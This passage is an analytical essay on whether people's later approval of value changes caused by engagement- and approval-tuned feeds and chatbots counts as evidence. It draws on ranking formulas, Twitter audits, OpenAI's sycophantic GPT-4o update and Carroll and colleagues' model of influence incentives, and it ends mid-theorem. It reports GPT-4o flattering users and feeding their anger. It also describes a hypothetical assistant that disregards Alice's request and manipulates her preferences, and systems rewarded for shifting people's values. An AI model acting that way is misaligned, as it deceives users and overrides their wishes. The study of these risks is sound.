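# Is Later Endorsement Evidence When AI Curation Is Optimized for Approval?

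## The argument and the terms it uses

Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos, songs or products that each user of a service sees. Chatbots write the material themselves. Companies keep adjusting both kinds of system to raise some measured response from users, such as time spent, return visits, likes or ratings. What users see over the years affects what they want and admire, so these may change while the companies optimize. If users later say that the change was good, it is unclear how strong this is as evidence that it was.

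Suppose that most adults in some country watch the same video feed for an hour a day. At the start, people usually tell pollsters that they admire those who do useful work without talking about it, such as a nurse or the neighbor who repairs everyone's boiler. Each year the feed shows a little more of people who perform their lives for an audience, though nobody at the company set out to change what the country admires. Ten years later, people usually name the performers instead, and most viewers see modesty as a lack of confidence. A survey then asks whether the country is better for the change, and 80 percent of respondents say yes.

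The survey answers fit at least two explanations. People may have been hiding their talents until the new attitude freed them, in which case they are reporting a real improvement. Or the feed may have made them lonelier and more anxious while also teaching them to admire the life that made them so. One would expect much the same answers in either case, because respondents answer with the values they hold on the day of the survey, which the feed has changed.

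### Terms

*Curation* means choosing, ranking or generating what each person sees, hears or reads, so it covers a chatbot's answer as well as the order of a news feed. *Engagement* is measured behavior, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. *Approval* is a favorable rating of an item, an answer or a service, such as a like, a thumbs-up or a survey score. Engagement and approval can easily differ, since a person can watch for three hours and then rate the evening badly. A *preference shift* occurs when exposure to a system changes what a person wants or values. *Endorsement* is a person's later judgment that a change in their own values, or in their culture, was good. The 80 percent in the example endorse a preference shift.

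People can approve of a single item, a whole service, or a change in themselves or their culture. A viewer who likes a clip has judged the clip, and a subscriber who gives the app four stars has judged the service, perhaps with its price in mind. Neither has said whether it is good to have become someone who enjoys such clips. These judgments can also conflict. A smoker may enjoy each cigarette and be content with the brand, yet wish he had never started. A company can collect ratings of items in seconds and by the million, but a judgment about a change takes years to form and must then be asked for.

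Saying that a change *served* people means that it left them better off by some standard other than their present approval of it, such as their health, their friendships, or what they would choose with fuller information. Someone who thinks that being better off just means approving of one's life will reject the argument at this point, because on that view a change that everyone endorses has by definition served everyone.

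### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in a paper on monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume, lists the paper in a bibliography of its research as the first reference to the law.

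Five years earlier, Goodhart and Crockett had studied whether the quantity of money predicts output and prices. Their initial results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). If such a relationship holds, a central bank can curb inflation by limiting the growth of money, and several central banks tried this in the early 1970s. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

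There are several ways to count money (cash alone, cash plus various bank deposits, and so on), and each central bank tended to pick the count that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account of the episode reposted by a blog on central banking, Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them in any case. But he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Three decades later, Goodhart (2006) still wrote that such a relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

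Goodhart describes the original remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It caught on anyway, mostly in the social sciences. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the auditing of British universities. Researchers have since distinguished several variants of the law, which differ in how the measure fails.

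A restaurant's online ratings are a fair guide to its food as long as nobody's pay depends on them. Suppose the owner starts giving waiters a bonus for every five-star review, and the waiters learn to offer a free dessert to anyone who posts one at the table. The ratings go up while the cooking stays the same, so a stranger learns less from the reviews than before. The diners' taste in food hasn't changed, though, and any of them could admit the next day that the meal was poor. The feed's optimization for approval also acts on the people who judge it, as if the restaurant could raise its ratings by changing its diners' taste.

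### The argument in steps

Applied to later endorsement, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The people who run the system tune it to raise approval.
2. Exposure to the system changes what people value.
3. The tuning keeps the changes that leave people approving and drops the others.
4. So people would approve of the surviving changes whether or not those changes served them.
5. So their approval does not tell us which of the two happened.

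The argument depends mostly on step 3, which doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome. Suppose the company tests two ranking rules on two groups of users for some months. Users under one rule gradually come to admire display and enjoy the feed more as they do, while users under the other grow impatient with display and rate the feed lower. The company adopts the rule with the higher ratings, devises two variants of it, and tests again. After a few hundred rounds, the feed has spread the tastes that go with high ratings. No round measured whether users' friendships lasted, so a change that damaged friendships could be adopted as easily as one that helped them, unless the damage affected the ratings.

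Nora Ammann's related argument in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change* is that a recommender platform with enough reach can steer the values it is supposed to predict. One objection, in a reply to her post, is that most recommenders today optimize only for the user's next response, so their lasting effects on people are accidental rather than rewarded by the training target. In the example above, the selection takes place in the company's tests, so it could work even if the recommender optimizes only for the next response.

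The argument has a gap between steps 3 and 4, because what people are approving of changes. The company's tests select for approval of items and of the service, while the survey ten years later measures whether people endorse a change in what they admire. To connect the two, the argument must assume that people whose tastes have moved toward what the feed offers will also be glad that their tastes moved. That is plausible, since they judge the change by the tastes they now have, but it is far from certain, as the example of the smoker shows. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave another example in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2026. He said that viewers of short clickbait videos may well regret the time they spend on them, while the market goes on rewarding the people who make them.

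The five steps concern only how much evidence the survey provides. They don't imply that the change was bad, and anyone who already had good reasons to think it was an improvement still has them.

Step 4 can be read in two ways, which weaken the survey as evidence to different degrees. In the strong version, the tuning guarantees approval. People endorse every change that survives it, good or bad, so the survey carries no information and step 5 follows strictly. In the weak version, the tuning inflates approval. It makes people more likely to endorse harmful changes than they otherwise would be, but they still endorse beneficial changes somewhat more often than harmful ones. Step 5 then has to be limited to the claim that approval is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

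Some invented figures illustrate the difference. Suppose there are 100 beneficial changes and 100 harmful ones. Without tuning, a majority of people later endorses 90 of the beneficial changes and 20 of the harmful ones, so a favorable survey is useful evidence that a change was beneficial. If tuning raises the figure for harmful changes to 60 and leaves the other at 90, a favorable survey is still evidence of benefit, but much weaker. In the strong version, both figures are 100, so a favorable survey is no evidence either way.

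Goodhart's law by itself supports only the weak version. Goodhart's usual wording is that a regularity "will tend to" collapse, although *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes a sentence from the 1984 text that omits this qualification. The strong version also requires the system to shape people's values closely enough to rule out regret. If Duvenaud is right about clickbait, today's feeds do not come close to this, though more capable systems might.

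### What *Gradual Disempowerment* supplies

Much of the material for the argument is in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which addresses a larger worry. The paper argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small advances in AI, without any sudden takeover. It circulated from January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view.

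Its section on culture treats beliefs, practices, values and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they benefit the people who adopt them, as a useful recipe does, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses. In the past both kinds needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited the harm, because a culture that badly damaged its own community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its rivals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gives the Cathars as an extreme example. He describes them as a Christian sect that believed in no violence and no sex.

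On this account, AI could loosen that limit because machines can create, select and pass on culture with less and less human involvement. It could also speed up cultural change. Companies already use recommendation algorithms and A/B tests (trials of two versions on live users) to make content more addictive, and Kulveit and colleagues expect stronger systems to search systematically for cultural products that hold attention or influence people. Societies took decades to become somewhat wary of spam and social media addiction. Faster change would give them less time to develop such "antibodies", and Kulveit and colleagues warn of cultural patterns that are "simultaneously appealing and deeply harmful". They also count one safeguard, people's ability to criticize their culture and steer it deliberately, for instance through education and public argument.

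In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues add that culture shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. Many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. They say one can still analyze how cultural patterns affect human welfare, but they give no standard there for doing so.

That footnote supplies step 2 of the argument in general form. The section also supplies part of step 3. It describes selection for spread, engagement and influence at length, but does not mention later endorsement. The warning about appealing and harmful patterns comes close to step 4, but it concerns appeal at the time, and people can later regret what they found appealing. Kulveit and colleagues do not draw the inference in step 5. Their case does not depend on it, since a harmful culture would be harmful even if everyone came to regret it. Steps 4 and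 5 add the possibility that nobody complains, and that people then mistake the lack of complaint for evidence that all is well.

Duvenaud came closer to this in the interview. He was answering people who say it would be a mistake to lock in today's values, because it would have been a mistake to let people a thousand years ago lock in theirs. He called that reasoning a "moral optical illusion". If people measure moral progress by closeness to their own values, the past will look worse the further back they look, and the future, if they could see it, would look more and more alien. People alive later will be glad that earlier generations did not get their way. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that this depends on there being no moral facts independent of what people believe. If there are such facts, later generations might approve of their own values because they have learned something,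 as they have in the natural sciences.

Duvenaud's point applies even without a feed or tuning, so it is broader than the five steps. It is also harder to use, because it discounts every later endorsement equally, including people's approval today of the abolition of slavery. The five steps give a reason to discount endorsements more when they follow a process of selection for approval. Abolition did not come from testing different versions and keeping the one with the best ratings, so that reason does not apply to it.

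The researcher Tom Davidson raises a different objection to the culture section. As Wiblin summarizes him, people will remain the main buyers of culture as long as they hold economic resources, so their preferences will continue to determine what AI systems produce. Duvenaud concedes that such a market may persist but expects it to be small compared with the culture that machines make for one another. Davidson's objection may well answer the fear of a culture without human customers, but it does little to weaken the five steps, because steps 1 and 3 work best in a market that follows human preferences closely.

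Duvenaud also cites a case in which users' attachment to a product, formed by using it, helped keep it available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it tried to retire the older GPT-4o, but gave way after an outcry from users who had formed intense relationships with the older model. The episode shows that these users approved of the service, but not whether their values had changed or, if so, whether they would endorse the change.

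The paper differs most from the argument on step 1, because Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about engagement, while the argument assumes optimization for approval. A feed that raises only watch time may leave people annoyed with themselves, and they could then report regret in a survey ten years later. The argument is stronger where companies also train their systems on what people say they like.

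## What feeds and chatbots are trained to increase

Step 1 of the argument is that companies tune their systems to raise approval. Outsiders can partly check whether this is true of a particular system. Meta publishes descriptions of what its models predict about each user, and X (formerly Twitter) has released ranking code. Company researchers write papers about some of the changes they test. Outside researchers can also collect what a system shows real users and compare it with what those users say they want.

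### The ranking score

Most large feeds work in roughly the same way. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes the process for posts from friends, groups and followed pages. The system gathers every post the user could see, and a lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Other models predict how the user would react to each remaining post. The system combines the predictions into a relevance score and ranks the posts by that score, with some adjustment so that the user doesn't get several videos in a row.

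Meta doesn't give the formula there, but the usual form is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, such as liking or replying to it. Each w is a weight that the company chooses, and actions that show displeasure get negative weights. Some terms use a predicted amount instead of a probability, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post.

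Suppose a feed predicts only three actions and must order two posts for one user. In one post, a neighbor shares photos of a boat he has restored. In the other, a politician insults the party the user votes for. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability, boat photos | Probability, insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Click "show less" | −20 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
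| **Score** | | **0.28** | **0.42** |

She is ten times as likely to like the photos, but the feed puts the insult at the top because the company counts a reply as worth ten likes. If a reply counted as three likes, the photos would score 0.21 and the insult zero. Readers can therefore learn fairly little about what a feed promotes from a list of predicted actions unless they also know the weights.

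X comes closest to publishing both. The code's documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a model derived from the company's Grok language model that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement. The final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the code's release to January 20, 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code, 125 seconds of predicted viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty, and five further adjustments are applied after the weighted predictions are added up. Twitter's first published formula, from 2023, apparently left out passive behavior such as pausing on a tweet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed that omission, arguing that rewarding such behavior spreads trashy content that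 people can't help looking at.

Meta's lists of what its systems predict mix engagement with approval. For short videos, the predictions in *Facebook Reels AI system* include how long the user will watch, whether they will finish, whether they will go on to further videos, and whether they will like the video, hide it or ask to see less of its kind. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* adds sharing a post, joining a group and taking a screenshot. *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* also lists an input that comes from a language model instead of the user, a rating of how informative each post is. A like or a click on "Interested" is a small act of approval, but most of the other items are things people do without judging anything.

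### Surveys, return visits and written requests

In 2022 Meta reported that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same, so even a like can be a misleading sign of what they want. For Reels, the company has since started showing a random share of users a one-question survey after a video, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company's older rules of thumb were right only 48.3 percent of the time when they identified a video as a match.

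Few people answer surveys, so Meta trained a small model to predict the answer any user would give about any video. The model uses the main system's existing predictions as input, and its own prediction becomes another term in the final formula. In the invented example, suppose the model predicts a 0.7 probability that the user would say the boat photos match her interests, and a 0.2 probability for the insult. With a weight of 0.5, the new term adds 0.35 to the photos' score and 0.10 to the insult's, so the photos now rank higher, with 0.63 against 0.52.

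In a test on more than 10 million users, the change raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 percent and cut low ratings by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, so approval and engagement can rise together. But the ratings in the test presumably came from the same question that supplied the training data, so their rise shows that the model got better at eliciting good answers to that question, not that it made people better off.

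In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), another group at Meta, tested which of three survey questions best predicts whether a user returns the next day. One asked whether a video matched the user's interests, one whether it was worth their time, and one how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses from 18 countries. Their model predicted next-day return correctly 78 percent of the time without any survey answer, and 83 percent with the answer about returning. The other two questions made no significant difference.

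Bakhshi and colleagues added the winning question to a live ranking system, again using a model that predicts the answer. A post gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a favorable answer is above 0.76, and loses points in proportion to the shortfall if it is below 0.38. Posts in between keep their score. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percentage points and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6 percentage points.

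The comparison shows that a ranking formula is likely to include the kind of approval that predicts return visits. Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to a considered judgment, but it did not help predict return visits, which the researchers wanted to improve. A company can also use retention to choose between versions of a ranking model in its tests. Meta reports that every deployed use of its Reels survey model improved its top-level retention measures. Through this selection, even a feed that scores items only on clicks can drift toward whatever brings people back.

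Users can now also put requests into words. On October 13, 2026, Facebook introduced Your Algorithm, a set of controls that lets people add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). They can also mark a post as "Interested" or "Not interested" and explain why in their own words. *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (Postoria, 2026), a marketing firm's guide to the announcement, notes that language models interpret these comments alongside the existing behavioral signals, and that Meta gave no public formula for weighting them. A request for less party politics might add a further term to a post's score, say −0.3 if the system classifies the post as political. If the term were only −0.01, the request would hardly change the feed.

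A written request differs from a click or a rating because people can ask for less of something they enjoy. The smoker who wishes he had never started could, in principle, ask the feed not to offer him cigarettes. Meta also uses words that people did not write for the feed. Since December 16, 2025, it has used their conversations with its AI to personalize posts and ads, a change Meta (2025) announced that October.

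### What people react to and what they want

Two groups of researchers have measured how far engagement can depart from approval on Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

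The tweets the ranking selected expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones and 0.24 more hostility toward political opponents. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The ranking's selection also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted such tweets, readers rated the ranking's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. In Twitter's own tests, the ranking had made people spend more time on the platform. So the ranking increased use but barely increased approval, and it lowered approval of political tweets. Because overall approval still rose slightly, the audit does not support the stronger claim that engagement ranking mostly gives people what they dislike.

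Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranks by approval. For each person, they took roughly twenty tweets, scored each one 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. Compared with those in the engagement ranking, the tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and were less partisan and less hostile. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement ranking.

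That result indicates that selection for approval might favor a more pleasant feed that contradicts its readers less. But the analysis was exploratory, and there were very few tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement ranking had picked. A platform with more posts to choose from might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility toward opponents fell a great deal without the feed becoming more one-sided. Their sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

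The second group compared the feed with people's values instead of with their opinions of single tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from each user's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values each post expressed.

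For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values by how much the person cared about them. They compared this ranking with two others, one based on how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed and one based on how strongly the algorithm promoted it. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.302 for the followed accounts and −0.150 for the algorithm's promotion. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts from those accounts that fit their values less well.

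The overall correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it was much stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, it was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans. The claim that X's feed worked against its users' values is therefore well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues attribute the gap to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no match, and for Democrats a slight mismatch. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded actions, but in the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. That weighting would produce the same result as the insult and the boat photos. This explanation has less evidence than the gap itself, since it rests on 961 actions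 by 149 people, and the researchers call for a causal test. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the university's account of the study, overstates the finding by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, which the paper did not find for likes and reposts.

The participants also overestimated how well the algorithm fit their values. On average, members of both parties perceived a slight match, but the researchers measured a mismatch. Someone who gives the whole service four stars may therefore be rating a feed somewhat different from the one they get.

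*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) reports that X did not answer a request for comment, but that X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied in a post. He confirmed that the algorithm had once favored replies and wrote that this was "no longer true". He called the model that predicts replies the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke. The month before, he wrote, the company had multiplied that model's weight by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If he is right, Epstein and colleagues identified the cause correctly, but their figures describe a feed that no longer exists. Judging a change in values that took ten years would require the weights for all ten, and X has published only some of them.

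Other studies also show a gap between what draws engagement and what people say they want from their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set which values they wanted their feed to favor, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts an ideal feed would put first.

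### Ratings as a training target: GPT-4o

Chatbots learn from approval more directly than feeds do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. It takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The company chooses the weights, as with a ranking score, but the reward changes how the chatbot writes, while a ranking score only picks among posts that others have written.

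On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy. By OpenAI's account, it also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began to withdraw the update the next day.

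Approval had influenced the release as well as the training. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Its standard evaluations also looked good, although none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

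OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, not only the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift. Because several changes may have contributed, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings on a model. It does show a major company training a model on approval and then relying on approval again to decide whether the model was good enough to release.

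User feedback, which OpenAI monitored in the two days after the rollout, also helped expose the problem. But the change was abrupt, and users already knew the product. If the same shift had come in small steps over two years, they would have had no recent version to compare it with.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. The natural remedy is to reward satisfaction over a longer period, which should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But this would also move the training target closer to the judgment that a later survey asks for, making favorable answers less informative. Similarly, the proposal to rank feeds by what users say they want may well produce better feeds, but it would make step 1 truer than it is now.

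### Placing a particular system

If users of a feed tuned purely for engagement later endorse a change in their values, the tuning gives little reason to discount that endorsement, because it did not select for approval. The reason to discount an endorsement is strongest when the company trained the system on ratings or satisfaction, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

Retention lies in between, because a company that rewards return visits has a reason to avoid whatever makes people quit. In the experiment behind *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose recommendations matched to what they actually wanted than to what they ideally wanted, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. Tuning for return visits would tend to filter out that kind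 of regret, but not the regret of people who keep coming back anyway, as most smokers do.

By this standard, X in 2024 was near the engagement end, and Facebook Reels has since moved some way toward approval. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven large platforms agreed that many of the platforms already use survey answers in their rankings. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are scarce. Chatbots are nearer the approval end, although users' ratings are only one of their reward signals.

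To place any other system, one would ask:

- Which responses count in the score or reward, and with what weights? A survey term with a tiny weight leaves an engagement feed much as it was.
- If the company uses surveys, what do they ask? "Does this match your interests?" and "Was this worth your time?" can favor different videos.
- Which measure decides whether a new version stays? It may reward approval or return visits even if the ranking score does not.
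- How soon after the exposure does the company collect the response? People often regret an evening only the next morning.
- Do written requests change the ranking, and can they outweigh behavior?
- Does the company ask users whether they are glad of how the service has changed them? None of the company documents discussed here mentions such a question. If a company did train on the answers, it would be optimizing for endorsement itself, and the argument would no longer have to assume that people who like what they see will also like what they have become.

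## Whether the training target rewards changing the people who judge

A system can gain approval because it shows people things they like better, or because the people have changed and now like what it shows. Step 3 of the argument is that tuning for approval keeps changes in people that raise approval. Whether it does depends on the training target, the quantity that tuning is meant to maximize. In simple cases, we can work this out with arithmetic.

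### A model in which people can change

Engineers usually use a Markov decision process to describe a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system takes an action, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each move from one state to another, and engineers train the system to find the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the largest total. The reward function stays the same throughout, so engineers who use it to represent what a user wants are assuming that those wants never change.

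Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their model has five parts:

- *States* describe the situation outside the person, such as which posts are available.
- *Actions* are what the system can do, such as showing a particular post.
- *Cognitive states* cover anything in the person that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
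- *Transitions* give the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the situation.
- *Reward functions* give the value that a person puts on each action. There is one for each cognitive state.

People can also evaluate what the system would do if they were in a different cognitive state. A sober man can judge the drinks a bartender will offer him once he is drunk, and he may well disagree with his drunk self. The same action can therefore have several values, and the model does not specify which should count.

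In practice, a company would estimate reward functions from people's clicks, ratings and answers. Carroll and colleagues point out that these estimates also pick up hunger, mistakes and passing moods, so a change in reward function covers more than a shift in preferences. For example, if a user learns that a supplement doesn't work and stops wanting ads for it, his reward function has changed under the model, although he values his health as much as before.

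The model defines influence by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. People would still change under that policy, since they grow older and talk to their friends. A policy *influences* a person if it alters the probabilities of the possible sequences of cognitive states:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Here θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₁ the state after the first step, and so on. A training target creates an *influence incentive* if every policy with the best possible score leaves the person different from how they would otherwise have been.

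The definition also counts side effects. Suppose a target rewarded a music service only for playing songs at random. If random play broadens listeners' tastes, this target has an influence incentive, even though broader tastes don't raise the score. Step 3 requires the more specific condition that the influence itself raises the score.

An influence incentive is not necessarily bad. A language tutor that did not change its students would be useless, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, treats influence on preferences as neither bad nor avoidable. The comparison with inaction is also hard to apply to a feed, because inaction could mean a chronological feed, an empty screen or no app. Carroll and colleagues concede that the baseline is hard to define in practice but consider it useful for analysis.

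### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one person, Bob, who can be in either of two cognitive states. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer. Once he is a believer, he wants the system always to show them, even if he were to stop believing. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

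Natural Bob values conspiracy content at −100 per step, and influenced Bob values it at +100. Natural Bob values doing nothing at 10, and influenced Bob values it at −100. These last two values come from a second, mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix. If Bob evaluates each step as it happens, the system scores −100 for the first showing, because he starts out natural. But that showing turns him into influenced Bob, so each later showing scores +100.

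| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 4 | 40 | −100 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 200 |

Over n steps, inaction earns 10n points and influence earns 100n − 200, so influence earns more when n is at least 3. Mixing the two doesn't help, because waiting a step before converting Bob gives up 100 points to gain 10, and leaving him alone after his conversion loses 100 points instead of earning 100. The target therefore has an influence incentive only when there are three or more steps, and the best policy then always turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

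An example in the appendix uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She values the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at +100 once she is energized. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be glad of what happens to Diana. The influence incentive is the same in both cases, so its presence doesn't show whether the change serves the person.

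The example may depend on convenient numbers. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should put the loss at far more than 100, and the longer the system will run, the higher he should put it. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own figures to match, and natural Bob could raise his again, without end. The reply doesn't show that the original figures are realistic. But companies mostly collect ratings on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars, so neither Bob could keep raising his figures. Natural Bob can give a single one-star rating, which a few five-star ratings from influenced Bob soon outweigh.

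### What the final Alice endorses

Bob's scores measure approval of single items, but the paper also describes a case closer to endorsement. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize users' future satisfaction, and in that training, soothing Alice's worries about her health led to more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant ignores her original request and supports her routine of unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and she endorses the influence that freed her from guilt. The Alice who made the request might have found this outcome horrifying and the assistant manipulative.

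She would probably also endorse the change if her worries had been groundless and the assistant had rightly talked her out of them, so her endorsement is as ambiguous as the survey about the video feed.

How strongly a target favors such outcomes depends on whose evaluation it counts. Write R(θ, a) for the value that a person in cognitive state θ puts on action a, leaving out the outside state for simplicity. Over n steps, two possible targets are:

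real-time reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + … + R(θₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

final reward = R(θₙ, a₀) + R(θₙ, a₁) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ₋₁)

Real-time reward scores each action by how the person values it at the time, as in the table for Bob. Final reward scores every action by how the person values it after the last step. Carroll and colleagues also examine six other formulas, which use other evaluations.

Final reward has a sensible rationale, since people are often better judges of an experience in retrospect. But Carroll and colleagues call it a "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores the evaluations of the person's earlier selves. Natural Bob rated the first showing of conspiracy content at −100, but it now counts as +100 because the Bob who evaluates it is already a believer. Influence therefore scores 100 in a single step, against 10 without it, and 400 against 40 over four steps. Real-time reward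 at least subtracts once for the objection of the person the system is about to change. Final reward subtracts nothing, so the system gains from any change that leaves the person pleased enough, however unwelcome it was at first.

Existing training methods loosely resemble one formula or the other. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase clicks come close to real-time reward, because users click based on their cognitive state at that moment. For a chatbot, the closer match depends largely on when people rate it. A thumbs-up after each reply corresponds to real-time reward, and a single rating of the whole conversation to final reward. Carroll and colleagues also liken standard chatbot training on human ratings to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If the whole response is treated as a single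 action, however, the same method optimizes only one step ahead.

The natural remedy after the GPT-4o episode is to reward satisfaction over a longer period. On this analysis, that would bring a chatbot's training closer to final reward, and training on users' later endorsement would be almost exactly final reward.

### A general result

Theorem 1 in the paper extends Bob's arithmetic to a class of cases. It assumes a finite model without chance events and a person with two cognitive states, natural and influenced, who starts in the natural state. The system can influence the person only by taking a particular action, which is available in some state the system can reach, and the person can never return to the natural state afterward.

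Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited number of steps. The theorem applies if, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, starting just after the influence) − max r̄(π₀, starting uninfluenced) > ε

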